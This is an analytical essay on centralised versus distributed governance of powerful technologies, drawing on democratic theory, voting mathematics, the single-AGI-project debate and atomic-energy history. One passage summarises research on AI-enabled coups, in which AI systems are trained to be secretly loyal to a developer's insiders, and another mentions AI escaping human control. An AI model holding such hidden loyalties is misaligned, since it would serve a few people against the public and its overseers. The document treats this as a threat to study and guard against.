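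This is a strong argument against giving experts permanent power, but not against giving them power that can be revoked. Dahl distinguished guardianship from delegation, in which elected politicians hand a task to an agency and can take it back. A nuclear regulator whose powers parliament can change is therefore compatible with his argument. This control is hard to maintain in practice, because politicians who understand nothing about reactors may not know when to take the power back.

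### When a majority is more likely to be right

Some questions have a correct answer, such as whether a chemical is poisonous at a given dose. In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out how likely a group is to answer such questions correctly by majority vote. His jury theorem assumes that voters choose between two answers, that each voter has the same chance of being right, and that their mistakes are independent, like separate coin tosses. If each voter is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, until it is almost certain to be right. If each voter is right less than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

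If three experts are each right 80 per cent of the time, the probability that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.128, for a total of 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6 per cent of the time. The same method gives the results for larger groups.

| Who votes | How often each voter is right | How often the majority is right |
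|---|---|---|
| 3 experts | 80% | 89.6% |
| 1,001 citizens | 55% | about 99.9% |
| 1,001 citizens | 52% | about 90% |
| 1,001 citizens | 49% | about 26% |
| 10,001 citizens | 49% | about 2% |

A crowd of barely competent citizens can thus do better than a few excellent experts. At 55 per cent accuracy, about 551 of the 1,001 citizens will typically be right, and a majority needs only 501. Chance usually moves the total by about 16 votes either way, so it very rarely falls below 501. But if each citizen's accuracy drops by six percentage points, to 49 per cent, the majority goes from almost always right to usually wrong.

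Independence matters even more, and people who read the same newspapers do not make independent mistakes. Suppose the information reaching the public is sound in four cases out of five, and each citizen is then right 60 per cent of the time. In the fifth case it is misleading, and each citizen is right only 35 per cent of the time. On average a citizen is still right 55 per cent of the time. But the majority is nearly always right when the information is sound and almost never right when it is misleading, so it is right about 80 per cent of the time instead of 99.9. Adding a million more voters would not help, because they would have read the same misleading reports.

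Experts have the same problem. If three experts rely on one study, they may be no better than a single expert, in which case the panel's accuracy falls from 89.6 per cent back to 80. For leaded petrol, funding research independent of Kehoe's would have been more useful than asking more people.

The theorem therefore favours neither the public nor experts in general. It does not apply to Dahl's choice between two nuclear strategies, because people who agree on all the facts can reasonably want different things. It also assumes that somebody has already reduced the question to two options, and whoever does that may have more influence than the voters.

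### The argument from emergency

Other writers have argued that neither voters nor committees of experts could act firmly enough if survival were at stake. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, wrote in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that people should give predictions of disaster more weight than promises of benefit, because modern technology could end human life. Future generations cannot vote, and present voters may refuse to make sacrifices for them. Jonas considered whether a well-meaning and well-informed tyranny could impose restraint more easily than a democracy. He thought it could, but he doubted that the communist states of his day would do so, since they too had promised their people abundance.

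Robert Heilbroner, the economist who defended soft determinism, argued in *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974) that population growth, environmental damage and the spread of nuclear weapons would cause crises so severe that only governments able to command obedience would get through them. He disliked this conclusion but thought the evidence pointed to it.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, gave the argument a more exact form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and only one person in a million wanted to use one, the police would have to stop nearly all of about eight thousand people worldwide.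 Bostrom describes measures that might achieve this, including making everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones so that officials could watch them at all times.

Bostrom explores this system without recommending that anyone build it now. He argues only that people should not be confident that the urn contains no black ball. He also warns that the same surveillance could help a despot stay in power. He is more willing to endorse slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if he is right about the black ball, his argument supports central control more directly than authoritarian control. An elected government could run very intrusive policing under court supervision, although it might not stay democratic for long.

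The best reply to all three writers is that rulers nobody can criticise do not learn of their mistakes. Dahl pointed out that subordinates distort the information they pass up to a powerful ruler, because bringing bad news is dangerous. Stalin's government, for example, backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading expert on crop plants, and he died in prison in 1943. In 1948 the authorities suppressed genetics altogether. Scientists who could see that Lysenko's methods did not work had strong reason to keep quiet, and farms went on using those methods.

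Nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone, as a defender of emergency rule could point out, but this makes criticism beforehand more valuable. Dahl noted that as late as 1982, the centre that would have warned the United States of a nuclear attack had no reliable emergency power supply. An outsider who noticed this could complain about it. A well-meaning tyrant would also need to hear about such faults, but might have frightened off everyone who could report them.

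Speed is the stronger part of the emergency argument, since parliaments are slow. But a society can grant emergency powers temporarily. The Roman republic appointed a dictator for a particular task and for at most six months, until Sulla and then Caesar held the office without that limit. The time limit matters less than who can enforce it, because a person who holds emergency powers and also decides when the emergency is over may never declare it over.

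### Technologies that seem to demand central authority

Arguing about who should rule would have less point if some technologies required a particular kind of rule. The American historian and critic Mumford (1964) argued in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since the first kings. Small-scale tools are controlled by the farmer or craftsman who uses them, while large systems depend on central command, as pyramid building did. Mumford thought modern people had accepted the large systems in return for a share of the goods, which he called a "magnificent bribe". His claim is hard to test because he also said that the danger did not come from any particular invention.

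Langdon Winner (1986) made the idea more precise in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* by separating the claim that a technology requires a certain kind of authority from the weaker claim that it fits well with it. He also asks whether that authority extends only over the people who operate the technology or over society as a whole. In 1872, for example, Friedrich Engels anticipated Heilbroner's point about steam mills when he argued that a cotton mill would need strict discipline even if the workers owned it. His argument concerns authority inside the mill, and he allowed that the workers might settle matters by majority vote, so what he called authority was not always authoritarian control.

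In the best-known example of design in Winner's essay, Robert Moses, who built much of modern New York, supposedly made the bridges over his Long Island parkways too low for buses, to keep poor and black people away from the beach. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, found that the story does not hold up. The rules for parkways already banned buses, other roads led to the beaches, and the evidence for Moses's motive came from two interviews given decades later. Moses may well have been prejudiced, but the height of the bridges made little difference. People could have changed the rule against buses, though they would then have had to deal with the bridges.

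Winner's strongest case is the atomic bomb. He argues that because it is so lethal, the people who handle it must obey a rigid chain of command under any form of government. This seems right for the soldiers and technicians, but a state has more choice about who commands them. Van Buuren writes in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* that every nuclear state has used secrecy and executive power to keep its public away from nuclear decisions, and that the American president alone has the legal authority to start a nuclear war. Yet a law could require Congress to approve any first use, since consultation is impractical mainly when enemy missiles are already on their way.

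*The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* raises a harder problem. It argues that no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because the people abroad whom the weapons might kill have no say. Changing the chain of command would not give them one, and the same objection applies to any technology with serious effects across borders.

Nuclear power is less closely tied to central authority. Winner feared that if reactors ran on recycled plutonium, the danger of theft would lead governments to spy on workers and citizens. France has recycled plutonium for decades and remains a democracy, and Austria's voters were able to reject their reactor. But the German economic research institute DIW Berlin found that countries thinking of starting a nuclear programme tend to lack democratic freedom. This may be because governments with weak opposition find reactors easier to build, not because reactors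 make governments authoritarian. Either way, the evidence fits Winner's weaker claim better than his stronger one. An AI developer's huge computing sites also need central management, but that does not settle who should appoint the managers or what they may do without permission.

### Two meanings of "democratic"

If people can choose how to arrange a technology, it seems natural that the public should decide. Richard Sclove, who like Winner compared technologies to laws, argued in *Democracy and Technology* (1995) that citizens should have a say in both. He described Ibieca, a Spanish village that got running water in the early 1970s. Women stopped meeting at the village washbasin, and social ties weakened. Few people would want to give up their taps, but Sclove objected that nobody had discussed what the village would lose or how it might keep some of it.

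Having a say over a technology could mean that a majority decides whether to allow it, or that people are free to build and use what they like under laws they can change. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, defends the second, pluralist meaning. He imagines a town that votes on every proposed building. If 80 per cent of the residents are Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, the town may well refuse a mosque. He thinks people similarly overlook a minority when they say that nobody wants data centres, since about a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily. Suppose a quarter of the public likes a product, half hates it and the rest do not care. A majority of those with an opinion would ban it, but Masley thinks their dislike is a poor reason to take it away from everyone else.

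Masley makes the same point about what AI systems tell people. More Americans view Jefferson Davis, who led the slaveholding Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably, and Masley is glad that the main chatbots do not reflect this opinion. He would rather communities with different values had their own models.

The obvious objection to pluralism is that people's choices affect others. When drivers chose to buy leaded petrol, for example, children who had no say in it breathed the fumes. The builders of a technology may also gain power over people who never use it. openDemocracy's *Frontier Politics* describes the leading AI developers as acting almost like states, without democratic oversight. If so, leaving these developers alone means letting them do some of the governing.

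Masley accepts much of this. He thinks the public has a right to stop people from having nuclear weapons, and to demand unusual measures if AI creates comparable dangers or concentrates power in a few companies. So he disagrees with the majoritarians partly about facts. He believes data centres impose no more on their neighbours than other industries do, and many of the neighbours disagree. Pluralism needs some recognised way to decide who is right, and in a democracy voters or the people they elect eventually make that decision.

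*A Roadmap for Governing AI*, a Harvard paper, argues for a broader approach it calls power-sharing liberalism, in which governments not only limit harm but also invest in public goods and democracy. This would address the worry about private power more directly than a vote on each new product would. But someone would still have to decide which products need permission.

One workable compromise is for majorities to make general rules about harm and leave people free to act within them. A town could limit the noise from any building, for instance, but could not refuse a mosque because of its religion or a data centre because residents dislike chatbots. Such a rule is harder to write for frontier AI systems, because the danger of a new system is harder to measure than noise. Experts could estimate the danger and say how unsure they are, but how much uncertainty to accept before a release is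 the kind of question that Dahl thought experts had no special claim to decide.

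## Models and arguments: one centre of control or many?

A society must choose between one centre of control and several, whether voters or experts judge how much risk is acceptable. Economists and political scientists studied this choice long before AI, in cases such as forests, police forces and fisheries. Their answers depend mostly on who has the relevant knowledge and how far the effects of a decision spread.

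### Knowledge that central bodies lack

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known argument for many centres of control in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). An economy depends heavily on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine stands idle or which supplier is late. This knowledge changes daily, and the people who have it often cannot write it down for a planning office. Prices let others act on it anyway. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, though few of them know why the price rose.

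James Scott, an American political scientist, described in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) how plans can fail when officials rely on a simplified picture. German foresters in the late eighteenth century began replacing mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, because they could count the trees and predict the income. The first crop did very well, but later crops grew poorly because the foresters had cleared away much of the plant and animal life that kept the soil fertile. Scott thought the worst planning disasters, such as Soviet collectivisation, also required a state willing to force the plan through and a society too weak to resist.

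R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* applies a similar argument to AI. The institute, an American free-market think tank, points out that some of today's leading AI firms were unknown a few years ago, and expects licences and reviews to make such firms less likely to emerge. The argument is persuasive about how people use AI, since a hospital probably knows better than a ministry whether a chatbot helps its nurses, but less so about whether a new system could help someone make a pathogen, which only a few specialists can test. Prices would not reveal that danger either, because they reflect only the costs that somebody pays, which is why the price of leaded petrol never included the harm to children.

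### Matching the decision to its effects

If one town wants two data centres and its neighbour wants six, a national rule of four each would disappoint both. The American economist Wallace Oates proved more generally, in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), that local decisions are at least as good as a uniform one if central provision saves no money and each area's decision affects only that area.

Spillovers are the main reason to centralise. Suppose a factory is worth 10 to the town that hosts it, but its fumes do 4 worth of damage to the town and 9 to people downwind. The town gains 6 and approves the factory, although everyone together loses 3. A body that answered to both places would refuse it. Oates therefore wanted the area a government covers to match the area its decision affects. For a frontier AI system, a town government might regulate the data centre's noise and a regional government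 the electricity supply. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, no existing government covers everyone affected.

When a technology has effects at several scales, one option is polycentric governance, in which several partly independent bodies make decisions and check and learn from one another. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom found an example in police forces in the 1970s. Small departments often patrolled the streets at least as well as large ones, but it made sense for them to share a crime laboratory. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. The ones that lasted tended to have clear boundaries, reliable monitoring, penalties that started small, and cheap ways of settling disputes.

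Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. Its developers are few and watch each other closely, but most of the people at risk are not developers. A developer also cannot inspect a rival's computers the way a fisherman can see his neighbour's nets. Polycentric bodies learn by comparing their mistakes, which works only if those mistakes are small enough to survive.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) nevertheless proposes a polycentric arrangement for AI, modelled on federalism and the separation of powers. It treats some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor alongside people, states and companies, because they already affect who gets a job or a loan, but it does not claim that they are conscious. Nobody can fine an AI system or vote it out, so it is hard to see how one could be accountable in Bovens's sense, and some person or organisation would still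 have to answer for it.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, where there were virtually none. Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed huge areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate a general problem. If any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, whether it happens depends on the most optimistic of them, so it happens too often even if they all have good intentions.

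Suppose five bodies each judge whether a technology is harmful, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the technology is harmful, the chance that all five recognise this is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. If any one of them can release the technology on its own judgement, the chance that at least one does is therefore about 41 per cent. With *N* bodies that each err with probability *p*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is about 65 per cent for ten bodies with the same error rate.

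Giving every body a veto creates the opposite risk. If the technology is good, the chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it is also 41 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Under majority rule, at least three of the five bodies have to make the same mistake, which happens about 0.9 per cent of the time.

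| Rule | Chance of releasing a harmful technology | Chance of blocking a good one |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any one of five can veto | 0.001% | 41% |
| Three of five must approve | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five must approve | 0.05% | 8% |

Five bodies can thus be much safer or much more dangerous than one, depending on the rule for combining their judgements. The best rule depends on which mistake is worse. If a wrong release would be catastrophic and a wrong refusal would only cause delay, requiring four approvals out of five is better than requiring a simple majority. These results, like Condorcet's theorem, assume that the bodies err independently. If all five rely on the same safety test and so err together, every rule in the table gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time.

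People can reduce the problem without holding a vote. Someone about to act alone can treat the fact that nobody else has acted as a sign that her own estimate of the action's value is too high. Bostrom and colleagues use a simple model where estimates have a typical error of 1. If two people are able to act, each should go ahead only if she estimates the action's value at more than 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. Letting the tallest person decide would also work, because height is unrelated to optimism.

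Someone must also decide who can vote. If only those able to act have a vote, as in a poll of AI developers, the vote leaves out most of the people affected, as well as anyone who thought the technology too dangerous and so never learned to build it.

Critics usually object that much progress came from people who ignored the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and colleagues doubt that their own principle would have improved history. Their hardest case is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the wider public might have voted for it, and that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones.

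The objection is strongest for disclosures like Ellsberg's, which told citizens what their government was hiding. It is weaker for releasing a dangerous capability, because the release can do damage before anyone can correct it.

### The single-project debate

People also debate whether one organisation should build the most capable AI systems. The debate usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do. A single project would have no domestic competitor, so the two-developer race game would not apply within its own country. It would have fewer copies of the weights to guard, and inspectors would have only one organisation to watch.

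Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, finds most of these advantages uncertain. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and separate companies sometimes compete on safety, for example by looking for faults in each other's systems. Pooling the West's computing power could give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to pause when the systems became dangerous. But China might pool its own resources in response, and a project that politicians had set up to beat China would be hard to pause.

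Security involves a similar trade-off. A merged project would probably be harder to steal from, but it would also be a more attractive target, and a very large one would have more staff and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson also think the government could provide or require strong security at several companies.

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No rival would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. Its founders could write checks into its charter, but a very powerful project might ignore them. Competitors are a more robust check because they do not depend on the project's consent. Hadshar and Davidson conclude, very tentatively, that a single project would probably do more harm than good. They are more confident that a well-designed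 version of either arrangement would be better than a bad version of the other.

Hadshar and Davidson reach their conclusion partly because they believe governments could regulate racing between Western companies fairly easily. That belief looks less safe now that the heads of the largest developers say they cannot slow down alone. The conclusion also depends on how likely AI systems are to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of a resulting catastrophe below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks it much higher could reasonably accept more concentrated power in return for a slower pace.

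Their prediction about China has some support. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that Chinese analysts already see the ties between American developers and security agencies as proof that Washington will put strategic needs above private safety commitments. A formal merger under the government would presumably confirm this view.

### An international project

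An international project might reduce the danger that one country dominates. The idea has a precedent in the Baruch Plan of 1946, which proposed international control of atomic energy. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI progress speeds up enough, the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) works out a version in detail, modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and the eight other founders would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier systems for AI research outside the project. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could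 make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, and so could any four of the other founders together.

Leaders of all nine founding countries would also have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. If each could use them alone, each would have a veto. If each also had an independent 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one would wrongly shut the project down would be 61 per cent. That may be acceptable, because a shutdown is reversible, unlike a release of weights. It is sensible to make shutting down easier than releasing weights, although a member might also threaten a shutdown in an unrelated quarrel.

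The plan leaves most of the world with little say. Forethought admits this is unjust but defends the plan as perhaps the only feasible way to restrain a single country. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate but less feasible, and the Security Council could deadlock over it.

Inspection can also be centralised without centralising development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described three possible futures to his staff, according to Inc. Russia, which relayed a report by The Information. In one, an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would audit developers and track their use of computing power. In another, the big developers would merge or work under a joint body like CERN, the European physics laboratory. In the third, which he reportedly mentioned for completeness, one company would become powerful enough to cut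 off everyone else's computing. An inspectorate would let one body oversee several separate developers, though it would need the cooperation of countries such as China.

### AI-enabled coups

The most serious argument against concentration is that whoever runs the leading project could use it to take over a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make this case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Until now, anyone seizing power has needed many helpers, who could refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

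Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could openly deploy military AI systems that obey him personally. A developer's chief executive, or a few engineers, could train systems to be secretly loyal to them, and the loyalty might survive when the armed forces adopted those systems. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to the systems best at planning, persuasion or hacking. They recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that independent experts test the systems for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the most capable ones.

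A coup is still possible with several projects, and more leaders are in a position to attempt one. In an invented example, each leader has a 5 per cent chance of trying. With one project and no rival to resist, half the attempts might succeed, which gives an overall risk of 2.5 per cent. With five projects, the chance that someone tries rises to about 23 per cent, but if rivals with similar systems can hold the success rate to one attempt in twenty, the overall risk falls to about 1.2 per cent. In this example, five projects are safer than one as long as fewer than about one attempt in ten succeeds. Rival projects therefore help only if their systems are nearly as good as the leading project's and their owners are willing to resist.

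The argument is about systems more capable and more trusted than today's, and nobody has carried out such a coup. But such checks are easier to set up before anyone has the power to refuse them.

### Restricting access or building resilience

Supporters of central control often favour non-proliferation, which means limiting who has powerful AI, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose this policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think it will fail because the knowledge spreads and the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls. They also think it creates single points of failure, since a flaw in one of a few dominant systems would affect nearly everyone. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand misuse. For example, an AI system asked to write a persuasive email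 has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, so it makes sense to put defences in email filters too.

This strategy needs defenders who can keep up with attackers. It works fairly well for software, because engineers can fix a weakness once they find it, though many organisations are slow to install the update. It works much less well against a new pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. Resilience alone would not be enough against a technology like Bostrom's black ball.

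The two policies can also work together. The Cairo Review describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. The company instead gave it to selected technology firms and organisations responsible for critical software. A temporary restriction like this can give defenders a head start, but it lets a private company decide who counts as a defender.

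Leicht, in *The New AI Policy Frontier*, points out that spreading AI widely faces a political obstacle because governments would lose the ability to intervene and could hardly get it back. He doubts that security officials will accept this while they fear a rival country that keeps central control. He therefore advises supporters of decentralisation to separate civilian uses of AI from military ones, but suspects that the same systems will be best for both.

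### Public ownership in the 2026 debate

Several Americans proposed in 2026 that the public should own the AI companies, wholly or in part. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that nobody should leave to oligarchs. He wanted the state to take the companies without rescuing their owners (*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, 2026). He also complained that the industry is embedding itself in the security state. Confiscation alone could make this worse, because that state would then own the technology outright.

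Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes waiting to see whether the companies fail. Their models cost a lot to train and lose their value within months, so investors may give up on the companies. The government could then turn the companies into national laboratories under democratic control.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take a 50% stake in the big AI companies and put the proceeds in a public wealth fund. Altman told Sanders he agreed with the principle but not the percentage (Euronews, 2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the idea a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026). Fortune (2026) objected that a stake in companies losing tens of billions of dollars a year could amount to a bailout.

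Owning shares does not necessarily bring control. When President Trump said he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he defended the government's earlier investment in the chipmaker Intel. The government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of the company and got no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A similar stake in an AI company might pay a dividend without letting the government stop a release. A half share could bring control, but it would also give the government a financial reason to approve the products it was supposed to regulate.

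A government can also gain control of companies without owning them. *Soft Nationalization* argues that a single government project is unlikely in the United States, and that officials will gradually gain influence over private companies through policy. The Cairo Review predicts that officials will first demand information about training runs and test results, then attach conditions to releases, and then integrate the companies into military and intelligence work. They would seize the companies only if these measures failed or after a crisis. At the third stage, the government might make a company's most important decisions even though shareholders still owned it.

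### How concentration changes accountability

Legal ownership is therefore a weaker guide to accountability than who can see what is happening, who can refuse, who can remove the decision-maker, and who can leave for a rival. The table compares four simplified arrangements in a democracy.

| Arrangement | Who can see | Who can refuse | Who can remove the decision-maker | Who can leave for a rival |
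|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several lightly regulated companies | Staff, and outsiders as far as each company allows | Each company, for its own systems | Shareholders, unless a founder controls the votes | Customers and staff |
| Several companies under one inspectorate | Also the inspectors | Also the inspectors, for every company | As above for the companies; elected politicians for the inspectors | Customers and staff, though not from the inspectorate |
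| One national project | Staff with security clearance, and perhaps some legislators | The project's head and the government | Voters, indirectly | Nobody within the country |
| One international project | Officials of the member countries | Members, under the voting rules | Each country's voters, for their own representative only | A member country, if it can build its own systems |

Secrecy is likely to grow as projects merge, because each one has more to steal and there is nobody outside to make comparisons. Voters can still remove a government that runs a secret project badly, but they may not know that the project was run badly. This weakens the idea that public ownership automatically makes a technology democratic. A national project could be more accountable than a company whose founder controls the votes, but only if people outside the project, such as legislators and courts, can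 find out what it is doing and act on it.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that managers listen more to complaints from people who could go elsewhere. A safety researcher at one of several developers can threaten to join another, while one at a single national project can only leave the field. But Hirschman also noticed that if leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first, and those who remain complain less. A company could lose its most cautious staff this way and become more reckless.

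Rivals also make refusals easier to get around, because a government refused by one developer can look for another that will do the work. Anthropic wanted to keep its systems out of mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon pushed back. If there were only one private developer, its refusal would be harder to get around, but a company would be making a public decision. If the state ran the only project, it would not need any company's consent, and any refusal would have to come from staff, courts or the legislature.

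Concentrating control in a single project reduces Bovens's problem of many hands, because the project's head cannot so easily blame other companies or agencies. But if she also controls the evidence and has no rival, people may know she is responsible and still be unable to impose consequences.

An inspectorate over several developers avoids some of these problems because it can see what they are doing and refuse permission, while customers and staff can still move to another developer. But it is still a single centre, and if it were incompetent or too close to the industry, it would inspect every developer badly. Letting a second body order a temporary halt would guard against missed dangers but cause more mistaken delays. Developers would also need a right to appeal unjustified refusals to a court that could examine the inspectors' evidence, including the secret parts.

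## Historical cases: atomic energy, biological weapons and recombinant DNA

Having inspectors oversee several separate AI developers is a fairly modest proposal. The Americans who first designed international controls for atomic energy began with much the same idea in January 1946, but within two months they decided that inspection alone would not work.

### The plan for a world atomic authority

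Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, headed a committee on American policy that gave most of the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who had run a large public electricity agency, and their physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their plan.

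Barnard and colleagues wanted to control the production of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb. Most of the work of making it is the same whether a country wants electricity or weapons. If countries merely promised not to build bombs, other countries could rely only on that promise and on what inspectors found. The group doubted that inspectors could find enough. A single uranium enrichment plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check up on individual employees as well as read the meters. Inspectors could not recognise a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. People skilled enough for the job would probably not want it, since it consisted largely of looking for signs of bad faith.

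*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. The authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world, run the plants that made fissile material, and leave safer work to countries and companies. This would make inspection much simpler, because any government uranium mine would be a violation and inspectors would not need to work out what the uranium was for. The authority would also do its own research, so that it knew at least as much as anyone trying to evade it.

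The plan depended on the scientific judgement that nobody could make a bomb without uranium, and on the hope that uranium was scarce. Barnard and colleagues did not expect anyone to reproduce the sun's nuclear reactions on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States exploded a hydrogen device six years later. Control of uranium would still have covered hydrogen bombs, because they need an ordinary atomic bomb to set them off. The supply of uranium was a bigger problem. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), uranium had turned out by the 1950s to be more abundant than people had thought, which made control of the mines unworkable.

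### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, which he did on 14 June 1946. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch made one major change by requiring that violators face certain punishment, which no country could veto in the Security Council. Acheson's committee had deliberately left out penalties to avoid suggesting that it mistrusted the Soviet Union.

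Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and discussing enforcement afterwards. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working. Either order would have left one side exposed for a while. The Soviet Union abstained when the American plan came to a vote on 31 December, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

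Baruch's critics blamed the plan's failure on his attack on the veto. They thought the attack was pointless as well as offensive, because if a great power broke the treaty, other countries could go to war with it whatever the Security Council's rules allowed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) agrees that the veto mattered little, but argues that the plan would very likely have failed even if Baruch had left it alone. Stalin had committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. American officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, and many expected their monopoly to last for years.

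The plan's first step was also one-sided, because it required a survey of Soviet uranium. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium and the secrecy of its scientists' progress. The Americans wanted both disclosed before they decided whether to proceed. Zaidi and Dafoe add that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed a great deal about Soviet defences.

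In the two-developer game, both players would rather pause together than race. Probably neither government preferred this in 1946, at least on terms that the other could have accepted. If neither did, better drafting would not have saved the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It reports a related conclusion by Boudreaux and colleagues, that rivals will not think a scheme fair if it locks in one country's lead. China would have the same objection to Forethought's proposed international AI project, which would give the United States a voting majority.

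Still, the plan is evidence that a government with a monopoly can at least consider giving it up. Zaidi and Dafoe emphasise that some supporters of international control were officials who normally thought in terms of national power. Much of that support disappeared once the Soviet Union refused the American terms.

### One agency that promoted and regulated

In 1946 the US Congress put the country's atomic energy under a single authority, the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five civilian members took over the bomb programme from the army. Presidents appointed the commissioners and a joint committee of Congress supervised them, so experts ran the technology under elected politicians.

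In 1954 Congress opened atomic energy to private companies. The new law gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both encouraging nuclear power and keeping it safe, according to the *History* published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now handles only safety. The Atomic Energy Commission also continued to make weapons, which the NRC counts as a third role.

The Commission's duty to promote nuclear power soon conflicted with its duty to regulate it. In 1956 a group of electricity companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. The Commission's own safety advisers said they did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run safely there. The Commission approved construction anyway and resisted publishing their advice. Ten years later part of the reactor's fuel melted, although almost no radiation escaped. An agency that only regulated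 might have made the same decision, but the Commission also had a reason to approve the reactor that was unrelated to safety, because Congress had told it to get a private industry started and few companies were volunteering.

Congress did little to check the Atomic Energy Commission, because leading members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted more reactors sooner. The committee should have questioned the Commission, as what Bovens calls a forum, but it largely shared the Commission's goals.

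The Commission separated its regulators from its promoters in 1961 and moved them to different premises in 1963, but both groups still reported to the same five people. Criticism grew in the late 1960s. Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the successor agencies, record that President Ford signed a law splitting the Commission on 11 October 1974. Congress had given the Commission both roles twenty years earlier. From 19 January 1975, the NRC regulated nuclear power, and a separate agency took over research and development.

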